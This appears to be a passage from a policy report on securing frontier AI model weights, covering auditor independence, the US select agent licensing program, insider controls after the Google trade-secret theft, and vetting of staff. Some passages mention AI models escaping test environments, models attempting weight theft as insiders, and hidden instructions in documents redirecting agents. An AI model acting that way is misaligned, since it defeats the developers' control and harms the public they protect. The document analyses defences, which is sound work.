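Companies usually choose and pay the firms that certify or test them. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow scope or describe a serious flaw gently. In the illustrative example above, the auditors cleared 30% of weak developers. If the hope of repeat business led them to clear 60%, a clean audit would raise the reviewer's confidence from 40% to 50% instead of 67%.

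Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so losing access to one developer wouldn't necessarily threaten its budget. But an evaluator whose work depends on access to frontier companies still has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

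Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less independent. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of the assessment teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the objection is valid regardless of who makes it. A developer may need to reject an evaluator who is a security risk, but it should have to give the reviewer its reason.

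People who recommend more auditing often stand to gain from it. *AI Security Priorities* lists three employees of Irregular among its authors. Irregular sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, and the three disclose that their recommendations could expand its market. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. A reviewer should be a little sceptical of these authors' estimates of what audits can achieve, although their interest doesn't make their proposals wrong and few other people know enough to write them.

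Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose standard contracts, so that developers can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and a public body to oversee the auditors. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the developer would have to pay for the audit.

A reviewer can get some of this benefit without a new institution. The developer could pay a fixed fee in advance to an auditor whom the reviewer picks from a list, and the contract could bar the developer from dismissing the auditor over an unwelcome finding. The auditor would send the full report to the reviewer and the developer at the same time, so the developer could correct factual errors but couldn't decide what the reviewer reads.

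## Inspection before work starts in the US select agent program

A developer can't choose a lenient examiner if the examiner works for the government. Since 2003, US government inspectors have helped decide which laboratories may hold select agents, the legal term for listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, smallpox and ricin. A laboratory needs a certificate before it may possess any of them, so the Federal Select Agent Program is a closer precedent for a review before training than any current rule on AI.

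Two departments run the program. The Department of Health and Human Services, through its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), handles threats to people, and the Department of Agriculture handles threats to animals and plants. They share responsibility for diseases that affect both people and animals. The health rules are in Part 73 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the agriculture rules closely match them.

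### From application to certificate

In its application, a laboratory describes its premises and planned work, and lists the agents it wants and everyone who will have access to them. It also names a Responsible Official, who must have authority to act for the organisation and must ensure that it follows the rules. The government approves this person only after an FBI records check. The Responsible Official must be physically present at the site and must arrange a yearly internal inspection of every room where the laboratory stores or uses agents. If the official leaves, the laboratory must tell the government immediately and can continue only under another approved official.

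The laboratory must also write a security plan based on a risk assessment of its own site, with protection that matches the danger of the agent. Every laboratory must lock its storage, admit only approved people and escort cleaners and repair staff, or take other measures that protect at least as well. A laboratory that holds the most dangerous agents, called Tier 1, also needs at least three barriers and an intrusion alarm. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. An egress cap on model weights similarly delays a thief, which gives the developer time to respond.

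Under the regulation, the government "may" inspect a laboratory before issuing a certificate. In practice, inspection is a normal step, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's (2025) annual report for 2024. Inspectors check all the laboratory spaces and documents against the application, and the laboratory gets its certificate once it meets every requirement. An AI rule should require inspection, because officials who can skip it will be tempted to do so when they are short of staff and a company is in a hurry.

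The government can refuse a certificate if the laboratory doesn't meet the requirements or if refusal is necessary to protect public health. The laboratory can appeal, but the refusal stands until the appeal is over. This rule is sensible for training runs too, because a developer allowed to train during its appeal might finish the model before losing the appeal.

Approval can be slow. The program approved seven new laboratories in 2024. One had applied that year, four in 2023, one in 2022 and one in 2019. Some of these laboratories may have taken a long time to build, so the dates don't measure how fast the inspectors work. But even a one-year wait would be very expensive for an AI developer whose chips were already installed.

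A certificate covers specific agents and activities at one location for at most three years. The laboratory needs approval before it changes the agents, activities or location. It must also meet the requirements for every agent on its certificate, including any it doesn't have yet. An equivalent rule for AI would require the security to work before there are any weights to protect.

### What inspectors check after the certificate

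Inspectors can visit without notice and copy any relevant record. For each stock in long-term storage, the laboratory's inventory must show where it is, who took it out and when, and who put it back. A separate log must record everyone who enters the area, with the date, the time and the name of any escort. An inspector can check whether the person who removed a vial on Tuesday also appears in that day's entry log, and two matching records are harder to fake than one.

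After a visit, program staff review their observations and the documents they collected, decide which rules the laboratory has broken, and consult lawyers if the rules are unclear. They grade each violation as low, moderate or serious. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) aims to send a final report within 30 business days, and a warning within ten if a violation needs urgent action.

Each laboratory must also test its security plan in a drill at least once a year, record any problems and revise the plan if necessary. The drill is weaker evidence than a red-team test because the laboratory designs it and can make it easy.

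The annual report for 2024 was still the latest in a July 2026 copy of CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*. At the end of 2024, the program covered 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access. It carried out 196 inspections that year:

| Type of inspection | Number in 2024 | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 141 | Check the parts of a registration most likely to break the rules |
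| Renewal | 24 | Review the whole laboratory before extending its certificate |
| Amendment | 15 | Check a change, such as a new room |
| Maximum containment | 9 | Review laboratories that need the highest level of containment |
| New laboratory | 5 | Decide whether to issue a first certificate |
| Compliance | 2 | Follow up on compliance problems |

A laboratory with serious problems can agree to a corrective plan under close monitoring. Otherwise the program expects it to fix them within 30 days, or it risks losing its registration. The program can suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it, or refer the laboratory to investigators who can seek fines. In 2024 the program did not suspend or revoke any registrations. It referred one laboratory to investigators for failures in its inventory and records, and one laboratory began a corrective plan.

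The program also notified the FBI of 14 security matters in 2024, but received no reports of theft. Nine of the matters were losses of agents, and eight of those resulted from poor record-keeping, such as using up a sample without updating the inventory.

The annual report gives no total for inspection findings. The closest published figures are for 2025, when the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports and two warnings of violations that needed urgent action. The program takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. It may be right, but the number would also be low if inspectors missed problems.

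Inspections also depend on the government's budget. All final reports were on time in 2024, but only 88% were in 2025. Of the 20 late reports, 19 were late because a lapse in funding limited the program's work from 1 October to 12 November. If a developer needed such a report before it could start training, a dispute in Congress unrelated to AI could delay the run.

### Texas A&M and the live anthrax

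In February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning equipment that held the bacteria. The university was supposed to tell the CDC but didn't. It also failed to report that three other workers had tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever.

The Sunshine Project, a small watchdog group, uncovered this in 2007 by requesting the university's records. Routine inspections had found none of it. The CDC then suspended all the university's work with select agents and sent a team that found many further violations, including access by people without approval. The university paid a $1 million penalty in 2008.

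The inspectors found much more once they had a reason to suspect the university. A reviewer of an AI developer shouldn't wait for a scandal before looking that hard. The reviewer could compare the developer's list of security incidents with help-desk tickets, access logs and what junior staff remember. An incident that appears in the logs but not on the list would be more worrying than one the developer had reported.

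The anthrax incidents had a different cause. In June 2014, a CDC laboratory sent anthrax bacteria that it believed were dead to other CDC laboratories, which weren't equipped to handle live ones. Dozens of employees may have been exposed. In 2015, the Army discovered that its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had been sending out live anthrax for about a decade, to nearly 200 laboratories in total. No one fell ill in either case.

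Locks and alarms couldn't have prevented these incidents, because staff sent the samples out themselves, believing they were harmless. The Government Accountability Office's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) found that nobody knew how many times between 2003 and 2015 laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. Under the current rules, a laboratory must validate its method for killing an agent, review it every year, and send a signed certificate with any material it has treated.

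An AI developer could make a similar mistake with a checkpoint that it thinks is too weak to be dangerous or no longer has dangerous abilities because they were removed. Staff might then copy it to ordinary servers or share it with a partner. The reviewer should ask who decides that a checkpoint no longer needs protection and what tests they rely on, including any run after further fine-tuning.

### GAO's criticisms of the inspectors

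GAO reviewed the program again after these incidents, and *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) concluded that the program didn't fully meet all the key elements of effective oversight. It wasn't fully independent, because the two departments that ran it also had laboratories that it oversaw. Inspectors who find a serious violation in one of these laboratories may embarrass their own department.

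ASIS International's *Containment Strategies* (2018) explains that the program also couldn't be sure it was inspecting the most dangerous work, because it had never assessed which activities posed the highest risk. GAO reported gaps in staffing and training, and the two departments had no joint plan for the workforce they needed. GAO made 11 recommendations in all.

Most inspections are now verification visits, which concentrate on the areas where the risk of a violation is highest. This is better than treating every room alike, but untidy staff training records may be a much more likely violation than a badly guarded freezer, and a much less dangerous one. An inspector of AI developers should start with the ways someone could copy the weights, and review the paperwork related to those first.

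An AI inspectorate could also lack independence. A department that buys AI systems from a company, or that wants American developers to stay ahead of China, has a reason not to delay a training run, so it would help to house the inspectorate in a body with no such interests. Inspectors who hope to work for a developer later also have a reason not to delay a run, and the waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors would help with that.

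### Chemical plants and radioactive materials

From 2007 to 2023, the Department of Homeland Security ran a similar program for facilities with dangerous chemicals. A facility with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to report it, and the department sorted the high-risk ones into four tiers. Each high-risk facility then wrote a site security plan, which the department approved after an inspection.

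The plans had to meet 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and detecting attacks, but the department couldn't require any particular measure. RAND's security levels allow the same flexibility, which is useful because a developer may find a better way of stopping a given attacker than the one on the list. The disadvantage is that someone has to judge each plan individually. In 2013, GAO estimated that the department would need another seven to nine years to finish reviewing the plans it had.

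Chemical plants could keep operating while they waited, so the backlog left them running without approved plans. A developer that needs approval before training would have to wait to start, and would press hard for an exception. A licensing system with too few reviewers fails in either case. The chemical program ended in July 2023, when Congress let its legal authority expire, and facilities no longer had to follow the plans the department had approved.

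For a 2007 report, GAO investigators also tested licensing by inventing companies and applying for licences to own industrial gauges that contain small amounts of radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, issued a licence within about a month without visiting or meeting anyone. The investigators altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity, and suppliers agreed to sell them many gauges. In Maryland, the investigators withdrew an application after state officials said they would visit.

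By 2016, regulators were visiting applicants. GAO submitted three more applications from fictitious companies, and officials refused two after seeing the sites. The third company got a licence for an empty rented site, because the official accepted a promise that the security measures would come later. In 2022, GAO reported that it had forged a licence instead of applying for one and bought radioactive material from two suppliers.

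A frontier developer won't be a fake company, but its security plan may well describe a cluster that is still under construction. A reviewer who only reads the plan can't tell whether the developer will carry it out. Even a visit doesn't help much if the reviewer accepts promises about what will be in place later. If a control isn't working during the visit, the reviewer should set a hold point and return before the developer passes that point. A chip supplier or data centre that relies on a certificate should confirm it with the body that issued it.

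### Adapting the procedure to AI

Much of the select agent procedure would work for AI developers with some changes:

| Rule for laboratories | Difficulty with model weights | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate before possession | Training creates the weights inside the developer's own systems | Approval before the first checkpoint worth stealing |
| One location for each certificate | A run may use several data centres, some of them rented | One approval that covers every place where a copy may be |
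| A Responsible Official on site | The people who control access may be far from the machines | One person who can stop the run, with a deputy at each site |
| An inventory of stored agents | Copies of checkpoints appear and disappear every day | Automatic logs, which inspectors test by tracing a copy |
| Approval before any change | Software and permissions change constantly | Approval for a short list of important changes |
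| Immediate reports of theft or loss | The original stays in place, so nothing is missing | Immediate reports of suspected copying |
| Suspension of work | Copies remain after training stops | A pause, tighter access and checked deletion of spare copies |

The rule on reporting theft would be a large improvement on California's, because a laboratory must report a stolen agent even if it recovers it and nobody is hurt.

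The program's definition of access is also worth borrowing. A person has access to a select agent if they have it or have "the ability to gain possession" of it. Applied to a model's weights, this definition includes administrators who could grant themselves permission to copy the file, even if they have never opened it. A developer that counts only the researchers who use the weights could miss some of the people best placed to steal them.

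Weights are easier to copy than pathogens, but a thief can copy either and leave the original in place. A dishonest scientist could take a tiny sample of bacteria from a vial, put the vial back and grow more at home, and an inspector who counts vials wouldn't notice. Inventory checks can reveal carelessness in either field, but a careful thief can get past them. The bigger difference is that somebody has to carry a pathogen out of the building, while a hacker can steal weights over a network from another continent. Walls and guards therefore protect weights less well than they protect pathogens, and inspectors have to spend more of their time on networks and permissions.

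The select agent rules are written for organisations that control the rooms covered by their certificates. An AI developer that rents a data centre may control the software while another company owns the building, employs the guards and repairs the machines. An inspector with a right to enter only the developer's offices would miss much of the security around the weights. Unless a law covers the data centre's owner, the developer would have to negotiate access for inspectors before signing the lease.

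Frequent changes are harder to handle. In 2024, the select agent program approved 960 amendments, or about four for each registered organisation. A developer that changed its software or permissions 50 times a day would need that many approvals in less than three weeks if every change required one. The reviewer could instead require approval only for changes that open a new route to the weights, such as a new storage site, a higher egress cap or a new group of people who can copy checkpoints. The other changes would be logged automatically, and inspectors could check a sample.

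The select agent program also requires laboratories that already have a certificate to get specific approval for a few kinds of experiment, such as giving a pathogen drug resistance that it doesn't acquire naturally, if this could make the disease harder to control. The program received two such requests in 2024 and approved both. A large training run is similar to these experiments because it may produce something more dangerous than anything the developer already has. A regulator could certify a developer's organisation and data centres every few years, then ask before each large run what has changed and whether the new model needs more protection. This would be much quicker than examining the whole company each time.

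A laboratory can apply to have a weakened strain excluded from the select agent rules, but the rules apply again if anyone alters the strain in a way that restores or increases its virulence. An exemption for a low-risk training run could likewise end if the developer later trains the model further or gives it powerful new tools.

### Why the precedent could mislead

Scientists know roughly what a listed agent such as anthrax can do before a laboratory applies to hold it. Someone reviewing an AI developer before training has only a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If that forecast is too low, the developer may pass every check for SL3 and then produce a model that needs SL4. The select agent program doesn't help with forecasting, so its procedure is useful only after someone has chosen the security level.

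The program's record is also weak evidence that inspection would stop the attackers AI developers fear most. The Federal Select Agent Program says that no laboratory worker has died from work with select agents in a regulated laboratory since 2003. That record is impressive, but it concerns accidents rather than theft. Laboratories may have had few thefts because few capable people tried. A state that wants anthrax can also get it elsewhere, including from natural sources, whereas only one company may have the weights of the best new model. An AI inspectorate would therefore need red-team tests that simulate realistic attackers.

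Licensing may also drive people out of the field. The number of registered organisations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. The rules may have contributed to the decline, although the three organisations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. In AI, a burdensome licensing system could protect the largest companies from competition or encourage developers to train abroad.

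The small number of companies makes this less of a problem. The European Commission sent its security questions to about ten developers, and an inspectorate that could manage 196 visits a year could visit each of them more than once a month. The inspectors could get to know each company's systems, so they wouldn't need to start from scratch before every run. It would be harder to find people who understand large AI clusters and are willing to inspect them on a government salary.

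## Controls against insiders

Much of an inspector's work on networks and permissions would concern people who already have access, such as an engineer who maintains the checkpoint storage. Background checks can make it less likely that a developer hires someone dishonest, but people change and outsiders can bribe them later, so the developer also has to limit what any one person can do.

### The theft at Google

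Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI supercomputers, so he was allowed to read confidential documents about them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The trade secrets among them concerned the chips, networking hardware and software that train AI models, not the weights of any model.

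In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The evidence at trial covered more than 2,000 stolen pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence didn't show that, when Ding copied the files, he knew or intended that China's government would benefit. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison (Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

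Google had many of the controls that a reviewer would hope to find. The indictment describes how Ding got past them:

| Google's control | What happened |
|---|---|
| Only staff whose work required it could read the most sensitive documents | Ding's work required it |
| A data loss prevention system monitored certain transfers out of the network | Ding pasted text into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection |
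| Google logged employees' file transfers | Google didn't find the 2022–23 uploads until it searched his history in late December 2023 |
| Google compared door badge records with login locations | A colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days in December 2023 while he was in China |
| Staff had to sign a confidentiality agreement and avoid competing work | Ding signed, then secretly became an executive of two Chinese companies |

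Google first noticed a problem after Ding uploaded more files from China on 2 December 2023. On 8 December, he told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his earlier activity only around 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. In the three weeks between the statement and the search, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, resigned, and downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer. If Google had searched his earlier activity on 8 December, it would probably have found the theft before that download.

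Google took 19 months from Ding's first upload to discover the theft, though he was not an especially skilful thief. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in August, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but he called it systematic and brazen at sentencing.

Ding's lawyers argued that a wide range of Google employees and contractors could read many of the documents (Infobae, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, 2026), but the jury still convicted him. Prosecutors and defence could both have been right about the facts, because "a subset of employees" at a company as large as Google may be thousands of people. A reviewer who is told that access is restricted should ask how many people have it.

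An insider couldn't paste a 2 TB weight file into a notes app, so weights are safer than documents from this method. But even an egress cap of 10 GB a day wouldn't have stopped Ding, because 1,000 PDFs averaging 10 MB each would fit within one day's limit.

### Limiting who can read the weights

Access minimisation means giving read access only to people whose current work requires it. Suppose, hypothetically, that one employee in 1,000 would steal the weights given the chance. If 500 people can each copy a checkpoint, the chance that at least one of them would steal it is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%. With 20 people, the chance is 2%. The restriction slows down the other 480, who can no longer open the model whenever they have an idea and may have to wait for one of the 20 to help. The 20 also have to include every administrator who can add people to the access list.

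Under a rule of no standing access, even those 20 people have no access most of the time. An engineer requests it for a specific job, and the system withdraws it a few hours later. If each engineer has access for four hours a week, a hacker who steals a password at a random moment has about a 2% chance of getting immediate access. The rule does much less against insiders, who can wait for a job that gives them a good reason to request access.

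Temporary access is most expensive when something breaks during a run. A $300 million run that lasts 100 days costs $125,000 an hour, so developers may keep emergency accounts that skip the usual steps rather than let the run stand idle overnight while an engineer waits for permission. This is reasonable, but a reviewer should ask for a list of every time someone used one in the past year. If engineers use them every week, they effectively have standing access.

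### Requiring a second person

With two-person approval, a theft by the group of 20 requires two willing thieves. The chance that the group contains two is only about 0.02%, but in a group of 500 it is 9%, so two-person approval is a poor substitute for a short access list. The calculation also assumes that each employee's honesty is independent of everyone else's, which is wrong if an intelligence service recruits one engineer and then uses that person to find another. Rotating the approvers, as NIST suggests, makes it harder for two colluders to arrange to handle the same request.

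Careless approval is probably a bigger problem than collusion. If honest approvers approve one bad request in ten, the group of 20 has about a 0.2% chance of losing the weights to a lone thief who tries once. That is ten times the chance that the group contains two thieves. An approver who handles 50 requests a day will presumably read few of them closely, so a developer should require approval only for a few important actions, such as exporting a checkpoint or changing who may read one.

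Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing the two-person rule with split cryptographic keys. Neither person's part can unlock the weights alone, so an administrator who switches off the approval software still can't unlock them alone. They also want at least one of the two to be a specially vetted custodian. However, the chips must use unlocked weights during training, so a split key protects stored checkpoints better than the copy in use.

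Separation of duties divides a chain of tasks among people so that nobody controls all of it. For example, one team runs the storage, another holds the encryption keys, and a third keeps the logs. A storage administrator who copies a checkpoint then has an encrypted file they can't open. The arrangement fails if people from two teams collude, or if one engineer covers for an absent colleague and keeps the extra permissions afterward. The main drawback is that researchers lose time, because a repair that one person could have finished in an hour now involves three teams.

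### Limiting what people can do with the weights

Most researchers can do their work without a copy of the model's weights. A developer can let them send questions or approved programs to the model through an interface that returns results but never the weights. Researchers then can't copy the weights deliberately or expose them by losing a laptop.

The interface still has to count what it returns. Suppose it lets researchers inspect 1,000 individual weights per request. Copying a model with a trillion weights would take a billion requests, which an automated program making 10,000 requests a second would finish in about 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could steal weights by combining operations that the system permits individually, and say that current AI chips lack mechanisms to prevent this. Whoever maintains the interface can also weaken it, so a second person needs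 to approve changes to its code.

Narrow interfaces most hinder researchers who study a model's internal workings. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding on the systems that hold the weights and require developers to test and cryptographically sign all code before it runs there. A researcher who is used to changing a line and seeing the result a minute later might get only a few attempts a day. These rules are probably too strict for a developer aiming at SL3, but a developer could apply them only to its most capable model and leave smaller models open for everyday experiments.

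Limits on removable media are meant to stop people from carrying the weights out. The developer disables the ports on its machines, locks the racks and bans personal devices from the server room. A complete ban on removable media is difficult because someone has to replace failed disks and, under the SL5 draft, large transfers between sites travel on encrypted physical media. A technician could take a failed disk that still holds a readable checkpoint. Encrypting every disk, destroying failed ones on site and having two people in the room greatly reduce what that technician could steal, unless the second person is helping. These controls barely affect researchers, since few of them need to enter a server room.

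### Logs that the person watched can't change

A log records who opened, copied or deleted a checkpoint. An administrator who can edit the log can steal the weights and remove the evidence. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so hiding a change to an old entry requires recomputing the fingerprints in every later entry. An administrator with full control of the log could do this, so the developer also sends copies of the entries directly to a system run by different people.

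Such a log doesn't prevent theft, and an administrator may be able to stop the recording before copying anything, so the separate system should raise an alarm when entries stop arriving. Someone also has to review the entries. A tamper-proof log would have made no difference in Ding's case, because Google's existing logs contained enough to discover his uploads once investigators searched them.

Monitoring reduces researchers' privacy, particularly if the developer combines computer logs with personnel records. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much monitoring is feasible under strict privacy laws such as those of California and Illinois. A developer could limit the intrusion by monitoring weight storage closely and employees' other activity much less.

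### OpenAI's shared repository

Restricting who can read the weights is less reassuring if the whole company can read how the storage works. In November 2026, NDTV carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had stored most of its code in a single repository. Five people familiar with the company's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's density and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it for them. Hacktron AI, a security company, said three of its researchers got into the repository in July after breaking into employees' ChatGPT accounts with the help of an Anthropic model.

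OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository doesn't contain the weights or critical details of its models. If this is right, the complaint mainly concerns algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect formal classification and compartments from ISL3 upwards, so a repository like the one the five people describe would not meet ISL3 for any valuable insight it contains.

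The reply doesn't settle whether the repository could help someone reach the weights. Companies often keep the settings that control access to storage in the same repository as their code, and engineers sometimes leave passwords there by mistake. A reviewer could borrow an ordinary engineer's account, search the repository for both, and then propose a harmless change to an access rule to see who has to approve it.

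Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't regularly reviewed the security of internal tools that employees often modified, including its test sandboxes. OpenAI says it now does. The reviewer should ask for the dates and findings of the last two reviews, which OpenAI could easily supply if the reviews took place.

### AI agents as insiders

Many accounts at an AI company now belong to programs. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that one agent may direct several layers of other agents. An agent that repairs a training run needs credentials, as an engineer would. If it uses an engineer's account, the log won't show whether the agent or the engineer acted.

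Interviewing job applicants, calling their former employers and threatening thieves with prison are controls for people, and they do not work on a model. The developer can test how the model behaves, but a new version may behave differently, and thousands of copies of one version may share the same flaw. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) argues that specialists in personnel security and in AI have so far learned little from each other, although the risks from AI insiders are even harder to understand than those from people.

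Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes how a malicious employee might use a well-behaved model to steal weights, and points out that researchers often work with versions that have no guardrails. Outsiders could try the same by hiding instructions in a document that an AI agent reads. An agent might also attempt theft without a malicious human, since models broke out of their test environments in 2026 without anyone telling them to.

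Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat", and some of the general rules in their draft already help against it. Experiments designed by a model must run in confined environments with few privileges, away from the systems that hold the weights. The custodian who must co-approve any operation on the weights has to pass personal interviews and reference checks, and so presumably must be human.

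Human approval takes a lot of staff time when agents do much of the work. If 1,000 agents each make five requests a day and a person spends two minutes on each request, the developer needs about 21 full-time reviewers. It will be tempted to let a second model approve the requests. A second model can filter out obvious problems, but if it is a copy of the model making the request, it may have the same flaw, and the insider would in effect be approving its own request. For full checkpoints, it would be simpler to give agents no access and have a person do the few jobs that require it.

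### What a reviewer should ask

| Question | Evidence | A worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many accounts can read a full checkpoint? | A list exported from the live system, including programs, agents and backups | A number of people, with no list of accounts |
| How many accounts can change the access rules? | The same kind of list, with last month's changes and who approved them | One administrator can add themselves |
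| How long does access last? | Start and end times for a random sample of requests | Access that renews itself |
| How often do approvers refuse? | The approval log, and an improper request sent as a test | No refusals, and most approvals within seconds |
| Who can change or stop the logs? | An attempt by an administrator to delete a test entry | The entry disappears and nobody notices |
| Can anyone remove a disk alone? | Server room entry records and the destruction record for a failed disk | Missing disks, or entries by one person |
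| What can agents do with employees' credentials? | One agent's actions traced back to the person who started it | The log shows only the employee's name |
| What happened the last time someone broke a rule? | The full record, from the first alert to the last change | Nobody ever has |

The number of accounts matters because an honest manager may count only the people with direct access. Suppose 20 researchers and several automated programs can read checkpoints, and 60 other engineers can change those programs' code. The manager might answer "20", but 80 people could get the checkpoints.

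If a company with thousands of employees has never caught anyone breaking an access rule, it probably isn't looking. If it has caught someone, the reviewer should check how far the investigation went. On 9 December 2023, Google could have reported that it had detected Ding's latest upload within a week, questioned him and obtained a signed statement that the files were gone. A reviewer who asked whether anyone had checked his earlier uploads would have learned that no one had.

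## Vetting the people with access to weights

Logs and approval rules reveal a dishonest employee only once that person tries something. Developers vet people to spot this risk earlier, by checking who they are and whether anything in their lives makes them likely to steal or easy to pressure.

### Six vetting schemes

Most companies make a few ordinary checks before hiring someone. The US government has stricter schemes for people who work with dangerous pathogens, nuclear material or state secrets.

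| Scheme | What it checks | Who decides | How often | How a person can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employment checks | Identity, past jobs, qualifications, sometimes criminal record | The employer | Usually once | Dispute errors in a background-check company's report |
| FBI security risk assessment for select agents | Fingerprints and government databases, for a fixed list of legal bars | The department that runs the program, using the FBI's findings | At least every three years | Written appeal to the department |
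| Suitability checks for the most dangerous select agents | Behaviour and reliability, including reports from colleagues | The laboratory | Before access, then continuously | Whatever the laboratory offers |
| Nuclear plant access authorisation | Identity, work history, credit, criminal record, references, a psychological assessment | The plant's operator | Supervisor's review each year; criminal and credit records at least every five years | Review by an independent manager |
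| Energy Department's Human Reliability Program | A security clearance, medical and psychological evaluation, drug and alcohol tests | An Energy Department official | Every year, with random tests in between | Reconsideration or a hearing |
| Security clearance | 13 guidelines covering loyalty, foreign ties, money, conduct and more | Trained government adjudicators | Increasingly by continuous record checks | Written reply, then usually a hearing or review panel |

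The FBI's assessment looks for specific disqualifying facts, such as a conviction for a serious crime, unlawful drug use or involvement with a terrorist organisation. This makes the decision quick and consistent, but a scientist who is deep in debt and furious with the laboratory can pass. The government added the suitability checks after the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years despite a history of mental illness. He died before the case could go to trial.

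Clearance decisions depend heavily on judgement. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues explain in *Security Clearance Guidelines in Brief* that no single problem automatically disqualifies an applicant. Adjudicators consider how serious and recent the conduct was, why the person did it, whether it might happen again and whether someone could use it for blackmail. A person with unpaid debts can still get a clearance if they fell into debt because they lost a job and are now repaying the money. But if any doubt remains, adjudicators must decide in favour of national security.

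Resolving doubts against a person is harsh when a developer is deciding whether to hire them. It is much easier to defend when the developer is deciding whether an employee may copy a checkpoint, because an employee who can't do that can usually still do useful work. A developer could therefore apply this rule to people who want access to the weights without applying it to every job applicant.

The Human Reliability Program is probably the best model for that small group, because it repeats its checks every year. A private company can't copy all of it, because federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors and restricts medical examinations of employees. But a developer could still copy the program's yearly review by a supervisor and require people with access to the weights to report new outside jobs or approaches from foreign officials.

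### Why most flags are false

Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, two of whom are real threats. Its screen catches 80% of threats and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, which would be very good for a test of human intentions. On average, it will flag 1.6 of the two threats and about 100 of the 1,998 honest people, so a flagged person has only a 1.6% chance of being a threat. For even half the flags to be correct, the screen could wrongly flag no more than about one honest person in 1,250.

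A developer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose 5% of its staff and still have a 20% chance of missing each threat. The flags are still useful for deciding whom to investigate, because a flagged employee is about 16 times as likely to be a threat as the average employee. At 20 hours per flag, one investigator can examine all of them in about a year, which costs far less than a frontier training run.

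A flag should therefore start an investigation, and any restriction in the meantime should be temporary. If the person can copy weights, the developer could suspend that permission for a week or two while it investigates. A second check that was just as accurate and made independent mistakes would reduce the flagged group to about six people, one of whom would probably be a threat. It would also miss some threats that the first check caught, so the two checks together would catch only 64% of threats, and the developer shouldn't treat anyone they clear as proven honest.

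Vetting is easier when few people have access. If only 20 people can read the weights, a screen that wrongly flags 5% of innocent people will flag about one of them, and the developer can investigate that person thoroughly.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, told a podcaster he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. The claim was widely reported, but NDTV gives no evidence for the figure. If each employee had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy, a company of 2,000 would have about an 86% chance of employing at least one. So someone could share Coxon's suspicion and still think that 99.9% of the staff were loyal.

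### When insiders turn

American studies of espionage, including a long series for the Defense Department on citizens who have spied since 1947, found that most spies decided to spy after they had started their jobs. Many were in debt, resented their employer or were going through a crisis such as a divorce.

Aldrich Ames had worked at the CIA for more than 20 years when he began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and he passed two lie detector tests while spying. Robert Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and started spying for the Soviets three years later. Unlike them, Ana Montes had agreed to help Cuba before the Defense Intelligence Agency hired her.

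These studies may make planted spies look rarer than they are. They cover only people who were caught, and a trained agent may be harder to catch than an employee who turns to spying because of debt. Government agencies also screened their applicants, so the studies leave out would-be spies who were never hired. AI developers have grown quickly with much lighter screening, so a larger share of their insider threats could be people who joined with bad intentions.

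Even so, checks at hiring can't stop most insider theft. If ten employees will eventually try to steal weights, but only two planned to when they applied, a hiring check that catches 80% of such applicants will stop 1.6 of the ten on average. A continuing check that catches only 30% of the other eight will stop 2.4.

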